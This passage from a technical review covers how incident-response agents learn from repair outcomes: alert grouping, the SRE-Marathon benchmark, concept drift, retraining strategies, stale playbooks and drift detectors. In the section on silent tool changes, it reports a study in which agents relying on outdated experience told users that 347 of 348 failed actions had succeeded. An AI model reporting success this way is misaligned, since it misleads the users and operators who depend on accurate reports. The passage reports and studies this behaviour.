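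Differences in storm size also create a bias, because faults in shared components set off the most alerts. Suppose a restart fixes nine small faults with 10 alerts each and fails on one storage fault with 910 alerts. The restart worked in 90% of incidents, but only 9% of the alerts have a success verdict. An agent that counts alerts would mostly learn how to handle storage faults, and would apply what it learned to all other faults.

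### Grouping alerts into incidents

Recording one verdict per incident avoids the double counting, but the agent first has to work out which alerts belong together. Zhao and colleagues deployed a method at China EverBright Bank that filters out alerts unrelated to the failure, groups the remaining alerts by similarity, and shows engineers one representative from each group. According to *Assess and Summarize* (2023), the method groups alerts with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins items lying close together, and chooses the alert at the centre of each group as the representative. Zhao and colleagues reported that engineers had to examine over 98% fewer alerts.

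A large reduction in alerts doesn't show that the method kept the right ones, since deleting every alert would be a 100% reduction. Yu and colleagues retested what appears to be the same method at Company-X. It removed 89–91% of alerts, and most of those it kept were important, but it also discarded many that engineers needed. Its results pointed to the correct root cause in 67.0% of cases.

In its developers' tests, AlertGuardian removed 93.8–95.5% of alerts and identified the correct root cause in 90.5% of cases, although they measured root-cause accuracy on only one of four datasets. To recognise noise, the system adds an imaginary alert that fires every minute. A model learns which real alerts tend to occur with it, and the system filters them out. This works for persistent false alarms, but it could also filter out alerts from a real fault that lasts for days.

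Similar wording does not reliably show which alerts share a cause. In the disk failure above, "SSD voltage" and "connection to Redis" have no words in common. Counting how often two alerts occur together works better for frequent alerts, but the most serious ones, such as an abnormal storage cluster, are rare. Kuang and colleagues therefore built COLA, which first compares pairs of alerts from the same region and ten-minute window, using their past timing and location. It sends only the uncertain pairs to a language model. The model also receives summaries of the engineers' instructions for both alerts, and these summaries list possible causes and effects. On three datasets from a large cloud company, COLA's F1 scores were between 0.901 and 0.930.

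*From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (Mysore, 2026) describes LOGOS, a system that groups faults using only text logs. It links log lines that mention the same machine, disk or task, and orders the affected components by when their first fault appeared. For 25 real outages, it produced a median of 12 groups over the last seven days, compared with a median of 1,658 alerts from the companies' own monitoring. Given these groups, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro named the exact cause in 10 outages and at least the right part of the system in 20. With raw logs, the figures were 4 and 9, partly because the logs were too long for the model to read in full.

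Given ungrouped alerts, Gemini also built confident but false explanations from unrelated alerts in two of five detailed cases. One of these outages began when virtual machines could not move between hosts after an upgrade. The cause was a defect that for two years had stopped a host from saving configuration changes to disk. From the raw alerts, Gemini first attributed the outage to a hardware-management program and an unstable network connection, then to the upgrade itself. An agent that wrote a lesson from either explanation would look for the wrong fault next time, even if its verdict of "recovered" was correct.

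### Overlapping faults in SRE-Marathon

Grouping alerts is hardest when several real faults are active at once. If a database fault and a payment fault both cause failed purchases, an agent may repair one and credit the recovery to an action aimed at the other. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) tests how agents cope with such overlaps. The benchmark runs two online shops and a train-ticket system, demonstration applications with 11, 20 and 41 services.

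A program inserts about 60 faults over an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold. The faults include defective code changes, wrong settings and network failures. The program removes each one after 4 to 12 minutes. About six faults are active at once on average, and 10 or 11 at the peak. The program then adds no new faults for another half hour. The agent starts work every two minutes and has 110 seconds to read the alerts, report incidents and make repairs. It can keep notes between these sessions, but nobody tells it when a fault begins or which alerts belong together.

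The benchmark scores each fault in three stages:

- *a* = 1 if the agent reports an incident that contains at least one alert from the fault. Each incident can count for only one fault, so putting every alert into a single incident earns credit for one fault at most.
- *b* = 1 if the agent names the right service and exactly what is wrong there, such as the faulty setting.
- *c* = 1 if the agent's repair works while the fault is still active. A recovery caused by the program's own clean-up doesn't count.

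The score is then:

score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × average over all faults of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3

Here *d* is 1 if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading a protected password, and 0 otherwise. Because of the products, a later stage counts only if the agent has passed the earlier ones. For example, if there are four faults and the agent passes all three stages for one, only the first stage for another, and none for the other two, its score is 100 × (1 + 1/3) / 4, or 33.3.

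Even with the benchmark's complete record of inserted faults, it is often impossible to tell which fault caused an alert. In the three applications, 39%, 76% and 47% of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault, based on timing and on which services depend on each other. An agent in a real company would know less, because it has no such record.

Tian and colleagues compared ten methods. The table shows five, with Kimi K2.5 as the language model for those that use one. The degradation column gives the number of failed or slow customer requests as a percentage of the number in a run where no agent acted, so a figure above 100% means the agent left customers worse off.

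| Method | How it works | Alerts linked to fault (*a*) | Cause located (*b*) | Repaired (*c*) | Degradation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Fixed rules group alerts, and a model plans repairs | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | Fixed rules only, no model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111% | 33.5 |
| ORBIT | Model chooses its steps and keeps a detailed memory | 76.8% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 25.6 |
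| ReAct | Model chooses its steps and starts afresh each session | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 87% | 25.4 |
| RAG | Model writes one plan per session from selected telemetry | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 151% | 23.5 |

The best score was 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of faults. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault. It did so for one of 57 faults in one application with Kimi K2.5, and two of 59 with GPT-5.6 Luna, the other model tested. Most methods acted, usually on the right service, but chose a remedy that didn't fix the fault. Both models are relatively cheap, and stronger ones would probably do better. Small differences in score mean little, because ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on three sequences of faults in the same application.

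ReAct seemed to repair a larger share of faults when there were fewer of them. It repaired 50% in runs with five faults, 18% in runs with ten, and 0.6% in the full runs. But the number of faults doesn't explain the whole difference, because each fault in the shorter runs stayed active until the end, which gave the agent more time to repair it. The share of faults whose alerts it grouped correctly fell much less, from 80% to 69%.

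SRE-Marathon measures how well agents work under noisy alerts, not the quality of what they learn. ORBIT can write lessons, and it can save a repair for reuse once the resolved incident passes a check. However, it never made a repair, so it had none to save. RSE-Bench tests learning more directly by deliberately giving agents mismatched outcomes.

An agent could still easily learn the wrong thing in this setting. Almost every fault ended because the program removed it, often soon after an agent had tried something. In one case, the coding agent Claude Code had to fix a service configured to run a software version that didn't exist. It made two useless configuration changes and attempted a third repair, which the benchmark blocked, before it found the correct rollback. Two minutes later, before the rollback could take effect, the program removed the fault. A health check at that point would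 have passed, making the rollback look like the fix. If the agent had stopped after the second configuration change, that change would have looked like the fix instead. Runbook marks an incident as resolved whenever its scripted action runs without an error. With a repair rate of 2.4%, nearly all the successes an agent learned from such records would be false.

### Errors that grouping creates

A method can wrongly merge two faults into one incident or split one fault into several. Two of the methods in SRE-Marathon merged faults by design. ReAct's software put every new alert into the oldest unresolved incident before the model processed it. Keep-agent's rules kept each incident open for the whole run, so a second fault in the same service went into the first fault's incident.

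When alerts from two faults are merged into one incident, the agent may repair one fault while the other keeps the incident open, which makes the repair look like a failure. If a second fault keeps 20% of incidents open regardless of the repair, a rollback that works 80% of the time has a recorded success rate of 64%. The error is systematic because busy shared services are the most likely to have two faults at once, so repairs on them will look worse than equally good repairs elsewhere.

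Splitting a storm into several incidents brings back some of the double counting. If a storm of 200 alerts ends up as 12 incidents, one recovery counts 12 times, which is still much better than 200. The agent may also treat each incident as a separate fault. In the Huawei example, it might restart the databases for one incident and free disk space for another. Freeing the space would end both incidents, and the useless restart would also be recorded as a success.

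Grouping by time and dependency requires a compromise between these errors. The system in *Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks* (2026) collects signals from a set time window and within a set number of network connections of the affected place, and its designers accept that some may be unrelated. If an unrelated fault starts nearby once an hour on average, a ten-minute window has a 15% chance of including one, and a one-hour window has a 63% chance. But the shorter window would split a cascade that takes half an hour to spread.

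Very common components can also cause faults to be merged. In LOGOS, an identifier that appears in almost every log line, such as one for a shared management session, would connect nearly all faults, so the system removes such identifiers before it traces how a fault spread. It also keeps only the largest connected set of faults. In 3 of the 25 outages, this discarded the set that contained the root cause, so a small group of alerts can matter more than the largest one.

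### Grouping by dependency and waiting for the storm to end

The best evidence for grouping by dependency comes from CoreSec, a system that finds the causes of network failures at Azure. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) reports on three years of its use and more than 700,000 incidents. In Azure's networks, each rack of servers connects to a rack switch, and dozens of rack switches connect to a larger switch above them. Some link or device is always faulty, usually without affecting customers. An older system added up weighted scores from different monitors and always named the component with the highest total as the cause, even when the network was fine.

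CoreSec uses the layout of the network instead. If at least two-thirds of the rack switches below a larger switch are unhealthy, it identifies the larger switch as the cause rather than each rack switch. For example, it reports 35 unhealthy switches out of 48 as one fault. A threshold of one half produced too many false positives, and three-quarters took too long to reach when data arrived slowly. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, CoreSec names no cause and passes the incident to an engineer.

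The share of incidents in which the system blamed the wrong component fell from 18–22% to below 1%. The drawback was that CoreSec at first named no cause in 10% of incidents, though this share fell to 1.5% as engineers added monitors. It can also miss a fault in a larger switch if fewer than two-thirds of the switches below it report problems in time. The figures may somewhat overstate CoreSec's accuracy, because the engineers who determined the true causes could see its answer. However, repairs triggered by a wrong diagnosis also fell by 80%.

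Early versions of CoreSec had a feedback loop that a learning agent could easily repeat. When CoreSec identified a switch as the cause of a problem, other teams' health summaries included that result, and CoreSec then treated the summaries as new evidence against the same switch. In some cases this hid unrelated failures for hours. Gaikwad and Pandey removed these summaries from the system's inputs. An agent that uses its own past diagnoses to group new alerts would also need to keep them separate from new telemetry.

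Waiting also helps, because the first alerts in a storm often come from the symptoms. CoreSec repeats its analysis every five minutes and gives its final answer after 16 minutes, since its slowest data source takes about 13. During that time it can move the blame from a rack switch to the larger switch above, but not back. A learning agent can wait even longer, because it usually doesn't need the lesson until the next incident. It could repair the fault at once and update its memory only after the alert rate returns to normal.

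The rule fails when storms don't let up. At Company-X, an agent that waited for fewer than 100 alerts an hour might never update its memory, and in SRE-Marathon new faults kept arriving for an hour. The agent could instead leave out every incident whose alerts fit more than one fault, but this would discard much of its experience and leave mainly isolated faults from quiet periods. A repair that works well on isolated faults may do much worse in a storm.

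## Concept drift: when a correct lesson stops being correct

A lesson can be right when the agent writes it and wrong a few months later, because engineers keep releasing new versions, replacing hardware and renaming services. Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between what an agent observes and what is true or what works. Better monitors and alert grouping don't prevent it.

### Changes in the faults and changes in what works

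Let *x* be the kind of fault that the agent sees and *y* the result of a restart, 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. P(*x*) is the probability of each kind of fault, and P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of each result for a given kind. The probability of a fault and a result together is:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

Either factor can change. Suppose restarts cure 90% of the shop's memory leaks and 20% of its database faults, and 80% of faults are memory leaks. Restarts then work in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of incidents. If developers fix enough leaks to bring them down to 40% of faults, restarts work in 48% of incidents. Only P(*x*) has changed, and the agent's lessons about both kinds of fault are still correct. But an agent that tracks only the overall rate would conclude that restarts have become less effective.

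Suppose instead that a new version of the shop's software moves the leaking data into a separate process, which keeps running through a restart. Restarts now cure only 30% of memory leaks. The faults look the same and are as common as before, but P(*y* | *x*) has changed, so the old lesson is now wrong.

Drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring. It is sudden when a release removes a setting that a repair relies on. It is gradual when a database grows until a restart that used to take one minute takes ten. It is recurring when a restart works for most of the year but makes outages worse in December, because a restarted server is slow at first and the others can't carry the Christmas traffic without it. An agent that overwrites its lesson after each change would have to relearn both lessons every year. It would do better to keep both and note when each applies.

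### Telling drift from a fault

Suppose the shop's checkout normally takes 200 milliseconds, and a monitor reports 400. There are at least four possible reasons:

| | What happened | Is 200 ms still the right standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The measuring program's clock jumped. | Yes |
| Anomaly | A burst of traffic slowed checkout for a minute. | Yes |
| Outage | A broken disk slows checkout until someone replaces it. | Yes, the repair should restore it. |
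| Drift | A new version checks each order for fraud, which takes 200 ms. | No |

An agent can usually recognize noise and brief anomalies within minutes, because the next readings are normal. Drift and a lasting fault are much harder to tell apart. Suppose engineers install the new version at 2 p.m. and the latency immediately doubles. For the first hour, the metrics would look the same whether the extra time came from the fraud check or from a defect. Waiting longer may not help, because a defect can last as long as the version does. Comparing machines with and without the new version, as Gandalf does, would show that the version caused the delay, but not whether its developers intended it. The agent would have to learn that from the release notes or the developers.

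Either mistake can produce a lasting error. If the agent rolls back a good version, the latency returns to 200 ms, and the agent records the rollback as a success even though it removed the fraud check. If the version was defective and the agent raises the alert limit to 500 ms, it learns to treat a fault as normal. A monitor that automatically relearns what is normal from the past week would make the second mistake without any decision by the agent.

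### How much history to use

Averaging more past results makes an agent less likely to be misled by noise but slower to react to change. If the change is steady, a short calculation gives the best compromise.

Suppose the agent estimates a repair's current success rate from its last *W* results. If a single result has variance *s*², the average of *W* independent results has variance *s*²/*W*. The results are also about *W*/2 incidents old on average. If the true success rate changes by *d* per incident, the average is therefore off by about *dW*/2. The expected squared error is the sum of the variance and the square of this lag:

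error = *s*²/*W* + (*dW*/2)²

The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to *W* is zero:

−*s*²/*W*² + *d*²*W*/2 = 0, so *W* = (2*s*²/*d*²)^(1/3)

A repair that works 70% of the time has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If its success rate falls by 0.001 per incident, or ten percentage points in a hundred incidents, the best window is (0.42 / 0.000001)^(1/3), or about 75 incidents. The table gives the typical size of each error, in percentage points:

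| Window *W* | Error from chance | Error from lag | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| 30 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 75 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 150 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| 300 | 2.6 | 15.0 | 15.2 |

The agent doesn't need to know the exact speed of the drift. If its estimate of *d* is double or half the true value, it chooses a window of about 47 or 119, respectively, and the combined error rises only to about 7 points.

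Wrong verdicts make the best window longer. If the monitor misreports a quarter of failures and a quarter of successes (*J* = 0.5), and the agent corrects its average for these errors, the best window grows to about 124 incidents and the combined error grows to 11 points. A noisy monitor therefore also makes the agent slower to detect that a repair has stopped working.

The frequency of the fault matters even more. Suppose a repair's success rate falls by 12 points a year. For a fault that occurs daily, the best window is about 157 incidents, or five months, and the typical error is 4.5 points. For a monthly fault, the best window is 16 incidents, or 16 months, and the typical error is 14 points. No window gives a good estimate for the monthly fault, because the system changes too much between incidents.

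The formula also assumes steady drift. If a release suddenly lowers a repair's success rate from 80% to 20%, the average over the last 75 incidents takes about 38 more incidents to fall below 50%. An average over the last ten takes about six. But a ten-incident window will show five or fewer successes 3% of the time when the repair still works as well as before. Drift detectors try to avoid choosing between a long and a short window by using a long history until there is evidence of a change and then discarding the old results.

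### Does retraining help?

The best measurements of drift in operations come from models that predict failures or flag unusual readings. Training these models involves the same choice between old and new data as training an operations agent, although the models don't repair anything. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, compared ways of keeping failure predictors up to date on three public datasets. Two cover jobs run on clusters of machines, one over 28 days at Google in 2011 and the other over eight weeks at Alibaba in 2020. For these, the models use a job's first five minutes to predict whether it will fail. The third covers hard disks at the storage company Backblaze from 2015 to 2017, and the models predict disk errors a week ahead.

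Failure rates changed considerably in all three. Google's daily job failure rate ranged from 0.5% to 3%, and it could differ more between neighbouring days than between days several weeks apart. Alibaba's weekly rate ranged from 21.5% to 39.1%. Backblaze's monthly rate fell gradually from 0.19% to 0.01% over 16 months, then rose to about 0.09%.

Lyu and colleagues trained each model on the first half of a dataset and tested it on the second half, one day, week or month at a time. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the results for random forests, which combine many decision trees:

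| Update strategy | Google | Backblaze | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Retrain every period | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Retrain when the error rate rises clearly | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Add a small model each period and weight all models by recent accuracy | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Adjust the forest continuously | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Retraining every period improved all five types of model the researchers tested, by 1.5% to 25.4% compared with never updating. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, improved the most, from 0.69 to 0.86 on the Backblaze data. The random forest at Google had little room to improve because it was already at 0.96.

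Continuous adjustment worked well only at Backblaze. Lyu and colleagues suspect this is because Backblaze's failure rate changed gradually, while the rates at Google and Alibaba jumped from one period to the next. Combining small models gave the best result at Alibaba, but on the Backblaze data the combination took about 18 times as long to make predictions as a single retrained forest. That could be a serious drawback when a system must assess hundreds of thousands of machines quickly.

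Retraining sometimes made the next period's predictions worse. For logistic regression at Google, this happened on 9 of 13 days, even though daily retraining raised the overall AUC by 10.3% over never updating. Lyu and colleagues also tested a strategy that used hindsight to retrain only when this would improve the next period's predictions. For neural networks at Backblaze, that strategy gained 7.0%, slightly less than the 7.8% from retraining every month, because an update that worsens the next predictions can improve later ones. A team that judges each update only by the next day's results may therefore reject useful updates.

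#### Recent data or all data

Retraining on recent data usually works at least as well as retraining on all the data, with some exceptions. Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, tested programs that flag unusual readings, retraining them weekly on 67 series of hourly traffic data from Yahoo and daily on 17 series of server metrics from Amazon's cloud.

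LSTM-AE gained more from retraining than the other programs did. It is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and flags readings that it reproduces badly. Its F1 score on the Yahoo data was 0.37 without updates, 0.42 after retraining on the full history and 0.46 after retraining on a sliding window of recent data. On the Amazon data, the scores were 0.31, 0.34 and 0.37. Old data apparently made the network worse at recognising what was now normal.

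Another program, SR, finds unusual points by breaking the series into frequencies. On the Yahoo data, the sliding window lowered its F1 from 0.25 to 0.19, probably because SR needs a long series. All these scores are low, and other researchers have criticised the labels in both datasets, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size.

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues, 2025) compared the energy used when random-forest failure predictors are retrained on a sliding window or on the full history, with data from Google, Alibaba and Backblaze. The sliding window used up to 25% less energy, and AUC hardly changed. The full history was more accurate only on the Google data, by at most 1.5%. Those data cover 29 days, so the model may have had too few examples. This fits the window formula, because when there are few results, chance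 causes more error than outdated data does.

#### On a schedule or after a change

Retraining only after a detected change can save a lot of work. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the random forest on the Backblaze data reached the same AUC of 0.90 with 3 retrainings as with 17. This method detects change by tracking the model's errors, so it only works once someone knows which predictions were wrong. In operations, an engineer often has to investigate the failure first.

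In the energy study, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues instead used detectors that need no labels because they compare only the distribution of the inputs. Compared with scheduled retraining, the best detector for each dataset cut energy use by about 40% on the Alibaba data, but by 10% or less on the other two datasets. One detector completely missed the drift in the Alibaba data, leaving the model about as inaccurate as one that was never updated. Two others triggered retraining so often on the Google data that they used more energy than the fixed schedule.

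Such detectors can detect changes in P(*x*) but not a change in P(*y* | *x*) alone. They would report nothing in the earlier example, where the memory leaks look the same but restarts no longer fix them.

For anomaly detection, retraining on a fixed schedule worked slightly better than retraining when a drift detector signaled a change. On the Yahoo data, LSTM-AE scored 0.46 with weekly retraining and 0.41 with the detector. The difference came mostly from missed anomalies, since the share of correct alarms was almost the same. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that the detector overlooked some changes. A schedule is therefore the safer choice if retraining takes few resources. But retraining only updates a statistical model, and many operations agents store their lessons as text.

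### Outdated playbooks

A playbook has no window that gradually removes old results. An instruction to raise the connection limit of the database "orders" stays in the agent's memory until someone or something changes it. *FixItFlow* (2026) lists outdated commands among the common weaknesses of troubleshooting guides written by people, so the problem is older than learning agents. Cloud systems make it worse because they change often. According to *TopoEvo* (2026), automatic scaling, software updates and configuration changes alter which programs exist and which depend on each other.

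The harm an outdated instruction does depends on how the system responds to it. If the team has renamed the database, the command will probably fail with a "not found" message, which wastes a few minutes but exposes the problem. If the old name now belongs to a different database, the agent may change the wrong one. And if the team has renamed the setting, the software may accept the old name, ignore it and report success.

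*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "schema drift" for the effect of interface changes on stored instructions. The survey describes version tracking and checks of stored tool use as essential but rarely implemented.

#### Experiments with silent changes

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a tool changes without an error message. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one calendar stores an event's participants under "attendees" and the other under "guests". The calendar accepts a request with the wrong field name but stores the event without participants. Six language models first completed a task and then attempted a similar one, on either the same version or the other. In a third condition, there was no earlier task.

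| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Gives a value's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |

Agents with outdated experience usually repeated their earlier request, often even when the tool's current definition listed the new name. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before their first change, whether or not their experience was still valid. When the documentation was complete, they reported 347 of 348 failures to the user as successes. An agent that judged its results by such reports would record another success for the outdated method.

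More experience made the problem worse. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task and 26% after ten. Outdated notes and skills did less harm than an outdated record of the full conversation. In tasks that the agent couldn't do without its memory, outdated notes and skills lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with valid ones, while an outdated conversation lowered it by 53.

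Simple warnings hardly helped. Adding version numbers and a notice that the service had been updated raised success from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when placed next to the user's request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the general instructions at the beginning. If the documentation didn't contain the answer, even the instruction next to the request left success at 25%.

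Having the agent read back the stored result after each change worked better, with success rates of 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. But it took more than twice as many model calls as a task with valid experience. For the shop's agent, this would mean checking that the running database has a limit of 200, instead of relying on the command's success message.

These were short office tasks with a single silent change, so the percentages don't apply to outages. The behaviour also varied by model. Qwen3.8-Flash checked its result after every change and nearly always recovered, while three others never did so when the documentation was complete.

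#### When memory is worse than none

Outdated memory did even more harm in StaleWorld, a benchmark that Ren and Zhang (2026) describe in *When Nothing Announces the Change*. An agent repeats a task six times in simulated applications such as a payment service and an address book. After the third attempt, the researchers change the data that determine the right answer, for example by giving a friend's phone number to someone else. In a parallel series, nothing changes. The table shows success rates in the last three attempts at 700 tasks:

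| | No change | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Memory without checks | 83.4% | 18.4% |
| Memory with checks | 80.7% | 70.6% |

Whenever an agent with unchecked memory had answered a question correctly before the change, it gave the old answer afterwards. In tasks that required an action, such as a payment, it chose the wrong target in 16.8% of attempts after the change, compared with 0.1% for an agent without memory.

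The benchmark exaggerates the problem in one respect, because every task in the right-hand column has changed, while in a real system most lessons are still valid on any given day. At these success rates, unchecked memory is better than no memory as long as fewer than about 18% of lessons are outdated. Memory with checks becomes the best of the three once about 5% are outdated. If 2% of a company's lessons became outdated each month and nobody removed them, the outdated share would pass 5% in the third month and 18% after about ten months.

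The thresholds depend on how well an agent performs without memory. In Xu and colleagues' tasks with incomplete documentation, memory would remain useful on average until almost half of it was outdated. A company with poorly documented systems therefore has more to gain from keeping old lessons, though each outdated one still does harm.

#### Checking what a lesson depends on

The checks in StaleWorld store the facts behind each answer. If the agent looked up a phone number to find out whom to pay, the memory stores the number and the contact it belonged to. Before the agent reuses the answer, a program looks up the number again and rejects the memory if the contact has changed. These checks caught all 537 outdated memories at the first attempt after the change. In a separate test with only irrelevant changes, the program didn't reject any valid memories.

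Ren and Zhang wrote these checks by hand for each family of tasks. When a language model wrote the checks for 87 new tasks, the success rate after a change was 55.9%, hardly better than the 55.2% without memory, but the cost was 23% lower. The checks also save nothing when an answer depends on so many facts that verifying them takes as much work as solving the task again.

Deleting lessons by age is simpler but less accurate. In a longer test with several changes, the success rate was 19 percentage points higher with memory that had checks and a repair step than with memory that expired after a set time. An expiry date removes valid lessons about rare faults and keeps recent lessons that are no longer correct. Under AWS's rule of deleting a memory file after two weeks without an update, an agent would lose the remedy for a monthly fault between incidents.

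Playbooks can also leave out some details that are likely to go out of date. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) describe how SDO writes its playbooks in terms of roles, such as "the affected service", and keeps the actual names in a separate summary of the application. SDO refreshes this summary as the code changes, so renaming a service needn't make every playbook that involves it outdated.

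For the lesson about the shop's connection limit, a program could check that the database and the setting still exist and that the software version is the same. These checks would catch a renamed service or a removed setting. They would not reveal that restarts now cure only 30% of memory leaks, because the agent can learn that only from the results of new repairs, which can contain errors. *Diviner* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing faults in large infrastructure, therefore treats past incidents as a source of hypotheses and requires current evidence for each one.

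## Drift detectors and their false alarms

An agent that learns from its repairs needs a way to detect when an old lesson no longer applies. A drift detector is an algorithm that tracks a stream of data or errors and raises an alarm when the stream seems to have changed. Many detectors track the recorded failure rate, which also changes when the monitor breaks, even if the system itself has not changed. If the agent responds to such a false alarm by discarding what it has learned, it loses knowledge that was still correct.

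### How three common detectors work

DDM, ADWIN and the Page-Hinkley test process results one at a time. For an operations agent, each incident would count as 1 if the monitor records a failed repair and 0 if it records a success.

#### DDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced the drift detection method, or DDM. It assumes that a learner's error rate falls or stays level as long as its surroundings don't change, so a clear rise indicates drift. It works as follows:

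1. After incident number *i*, DDM calculates the failure rate so far, *p*, and its standard deviation, *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*i*).
2. It stores the values of *p* and *s* from the moment when their sum was lowest. These are *p*min and *s*min.
3. If *p* + *s* reaches *p*min + 2*s*min, DDM issues a warning and starts to store incidents.
4. If *p* + *s* reaches *p*min + 3*s*min, DDM declares drift. The learner discards its old model and trains a new one on the incidents since the warning. If the rate falls back first, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

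DDM needs to store only a few numbers and the incidents since the last warning. Gama and colleagues equate the two levels with 95% and 99% confidence, but these percentages don't limit the number of false alarms over time. DDM repeats the test after every incident, and it compares the current error rate with the lowest one so far, which is probably low partly by chance.

In Gama and colleagues' experiments, DDM helped flexible models most. On an artificial dataset in which the correct answers reversed halfway through, it cut a neural network's final error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%. A perceptron, a much simpler model, gained little or nothing on most datasets. On real Australian electricity prices, a decision tree trained on all past data got 18.7% of its predictions for the last day wrong, compared with 10.4% with DDM. The error rate with DDM matched the lowest the researchers found when they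 tried 134 training periods in hindsight. The accuracy of the labels did not change in any of these tests.

#### ADWIN

DDM averages over all incidents since its last reset, so a long history makes it slow. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced, compares older results with newer ones instead. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part with *n*₀ results and a newer part with *n*₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN drops the oldest results and checks again. The threshold is:

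*ε* = √(ln(4*n*/*δ*) / (2*m*)), where *n* = *n*₀ + *n*₁ and 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁

The user sets *δ*, often to 0.002. With 250 results in each part, *ε* is about 0.24, so the failure rate must change by about 24 percentage points to raise an alarm. With 25,000 in each part, a change of less than 3 points is enough.

Unlike DDM, ADWIN comes with mathematical guarantees. If the true rate is constant, the chance that ADWIN shortens the window at any one step is at most *δ*. With *δ* = 0.002, this still allows an average of up to two false alarms per 1,000 incidents, although the real number is usually much lower. If the rates in the two parts of the window differ by more than 2*ε*, ADWIN shortens the window with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. Both guarantees assume that results are independent, which is false if an agent records every alert in a storm as a separate result.

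ADWIN also saves memory by grouping old results and storing only each group's total. Group sizes double further back in time, so a window of a million results needs roughly 100 totals.

#### The Page-Hinkley test

The Page-Hinkley test goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. It adds up how far results exceed their running average:

new sum = max(0, old sum + result − average − slack)

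The test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit. If repairs fail 10% of the time, each failure adds about 0.9 and each success subtracts about 0.1, so they roughly cancel over time. A small constant, the slack, pulls the sum back towards zero in quiet periods. CapyMOA, an open-source library for learning from data streams, sets the slack to 0.005 and the limit to 50 by default. It also waits for at least 30 results and multiplies the old sum by 0.9999 at each step, so older results gradually count less.

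The statistician Bourazas explains in lecture slides that such a running total can detect a small, lasting shift much faster than a test that uses only the latest reading. The method is in a certain sense optimal for a shift of a known size, but a team rarely knows in advance how much worse a repair will become. It also needs the least memory of the three. datadriftR's *PageHinkley*, which documents a version for the R programming language, lists only a running average, a count and the sum as values that change with the data.

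### A false alarm caused by the monitor

Suppose an agent's repairs fail in 10% of incidents and its monitor is always right. After 500 incidents, *p*min is 0.10 and *s*min is √(0.10 × 0.90/500) = 0.0134, so DDM's drift threshold is 0.10 + 3 × 0.0134 = 0.140. A defect then makes the monitor flip 10% of its verdicts at random. The system and the agent are the same as before, but the recorded failure rate for new incidents becomes:

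0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18

After *k* more incidents, the expected failure rate over the whole history is (50 + 0.18*k*)/(500 + *k*). It rises slowly because the 500 earlier incidents still count:

| Incidents since the defect | Recorded failure rate *p* | *s* | *p* + *s* | DDM's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0134 | 0.113 | None |
| 106 | 0.114 | 0.0129 | 0.127 | Warning |
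| 273 | 0.128 | 0.0120 | 0.140 | Drift |

These are averages, and chance can easily move the alarm a hundred incidents earlier or later. When DDM signals drift, the agent discards everything it learned from the first 606 incidents, 500 of which had correct verdicts. It relearns from the 167 incidents since the warning, all of which occurred while the monitor was broken. If the agent handles ten equally common kinds of fault, it now has about 17 incidents for each kind instead of 77.

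Repairing the monitor doesn't prompt the agent to restore its old knowledge, because the recorded failure rate falls back to 10% and DDM reacts only to increases. Repairing a monitor can even cause a false alarm. If a monitor has missed half of all failures from the beginning, the agent's recorded failure rate is 5%. Once engineers fix the monitor, the recorded rate rises to the true 10%, and DDM declares drift about 350 incidents later.

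A better statistical test cannot solve this problem, because the recorded results would have looked the same if the monitor had stayed accurate and repairs had begun to fail 18% of the time. To tell whether the monitor or the repairs changed, the agent needs evidence other than the monitor's verdicts.

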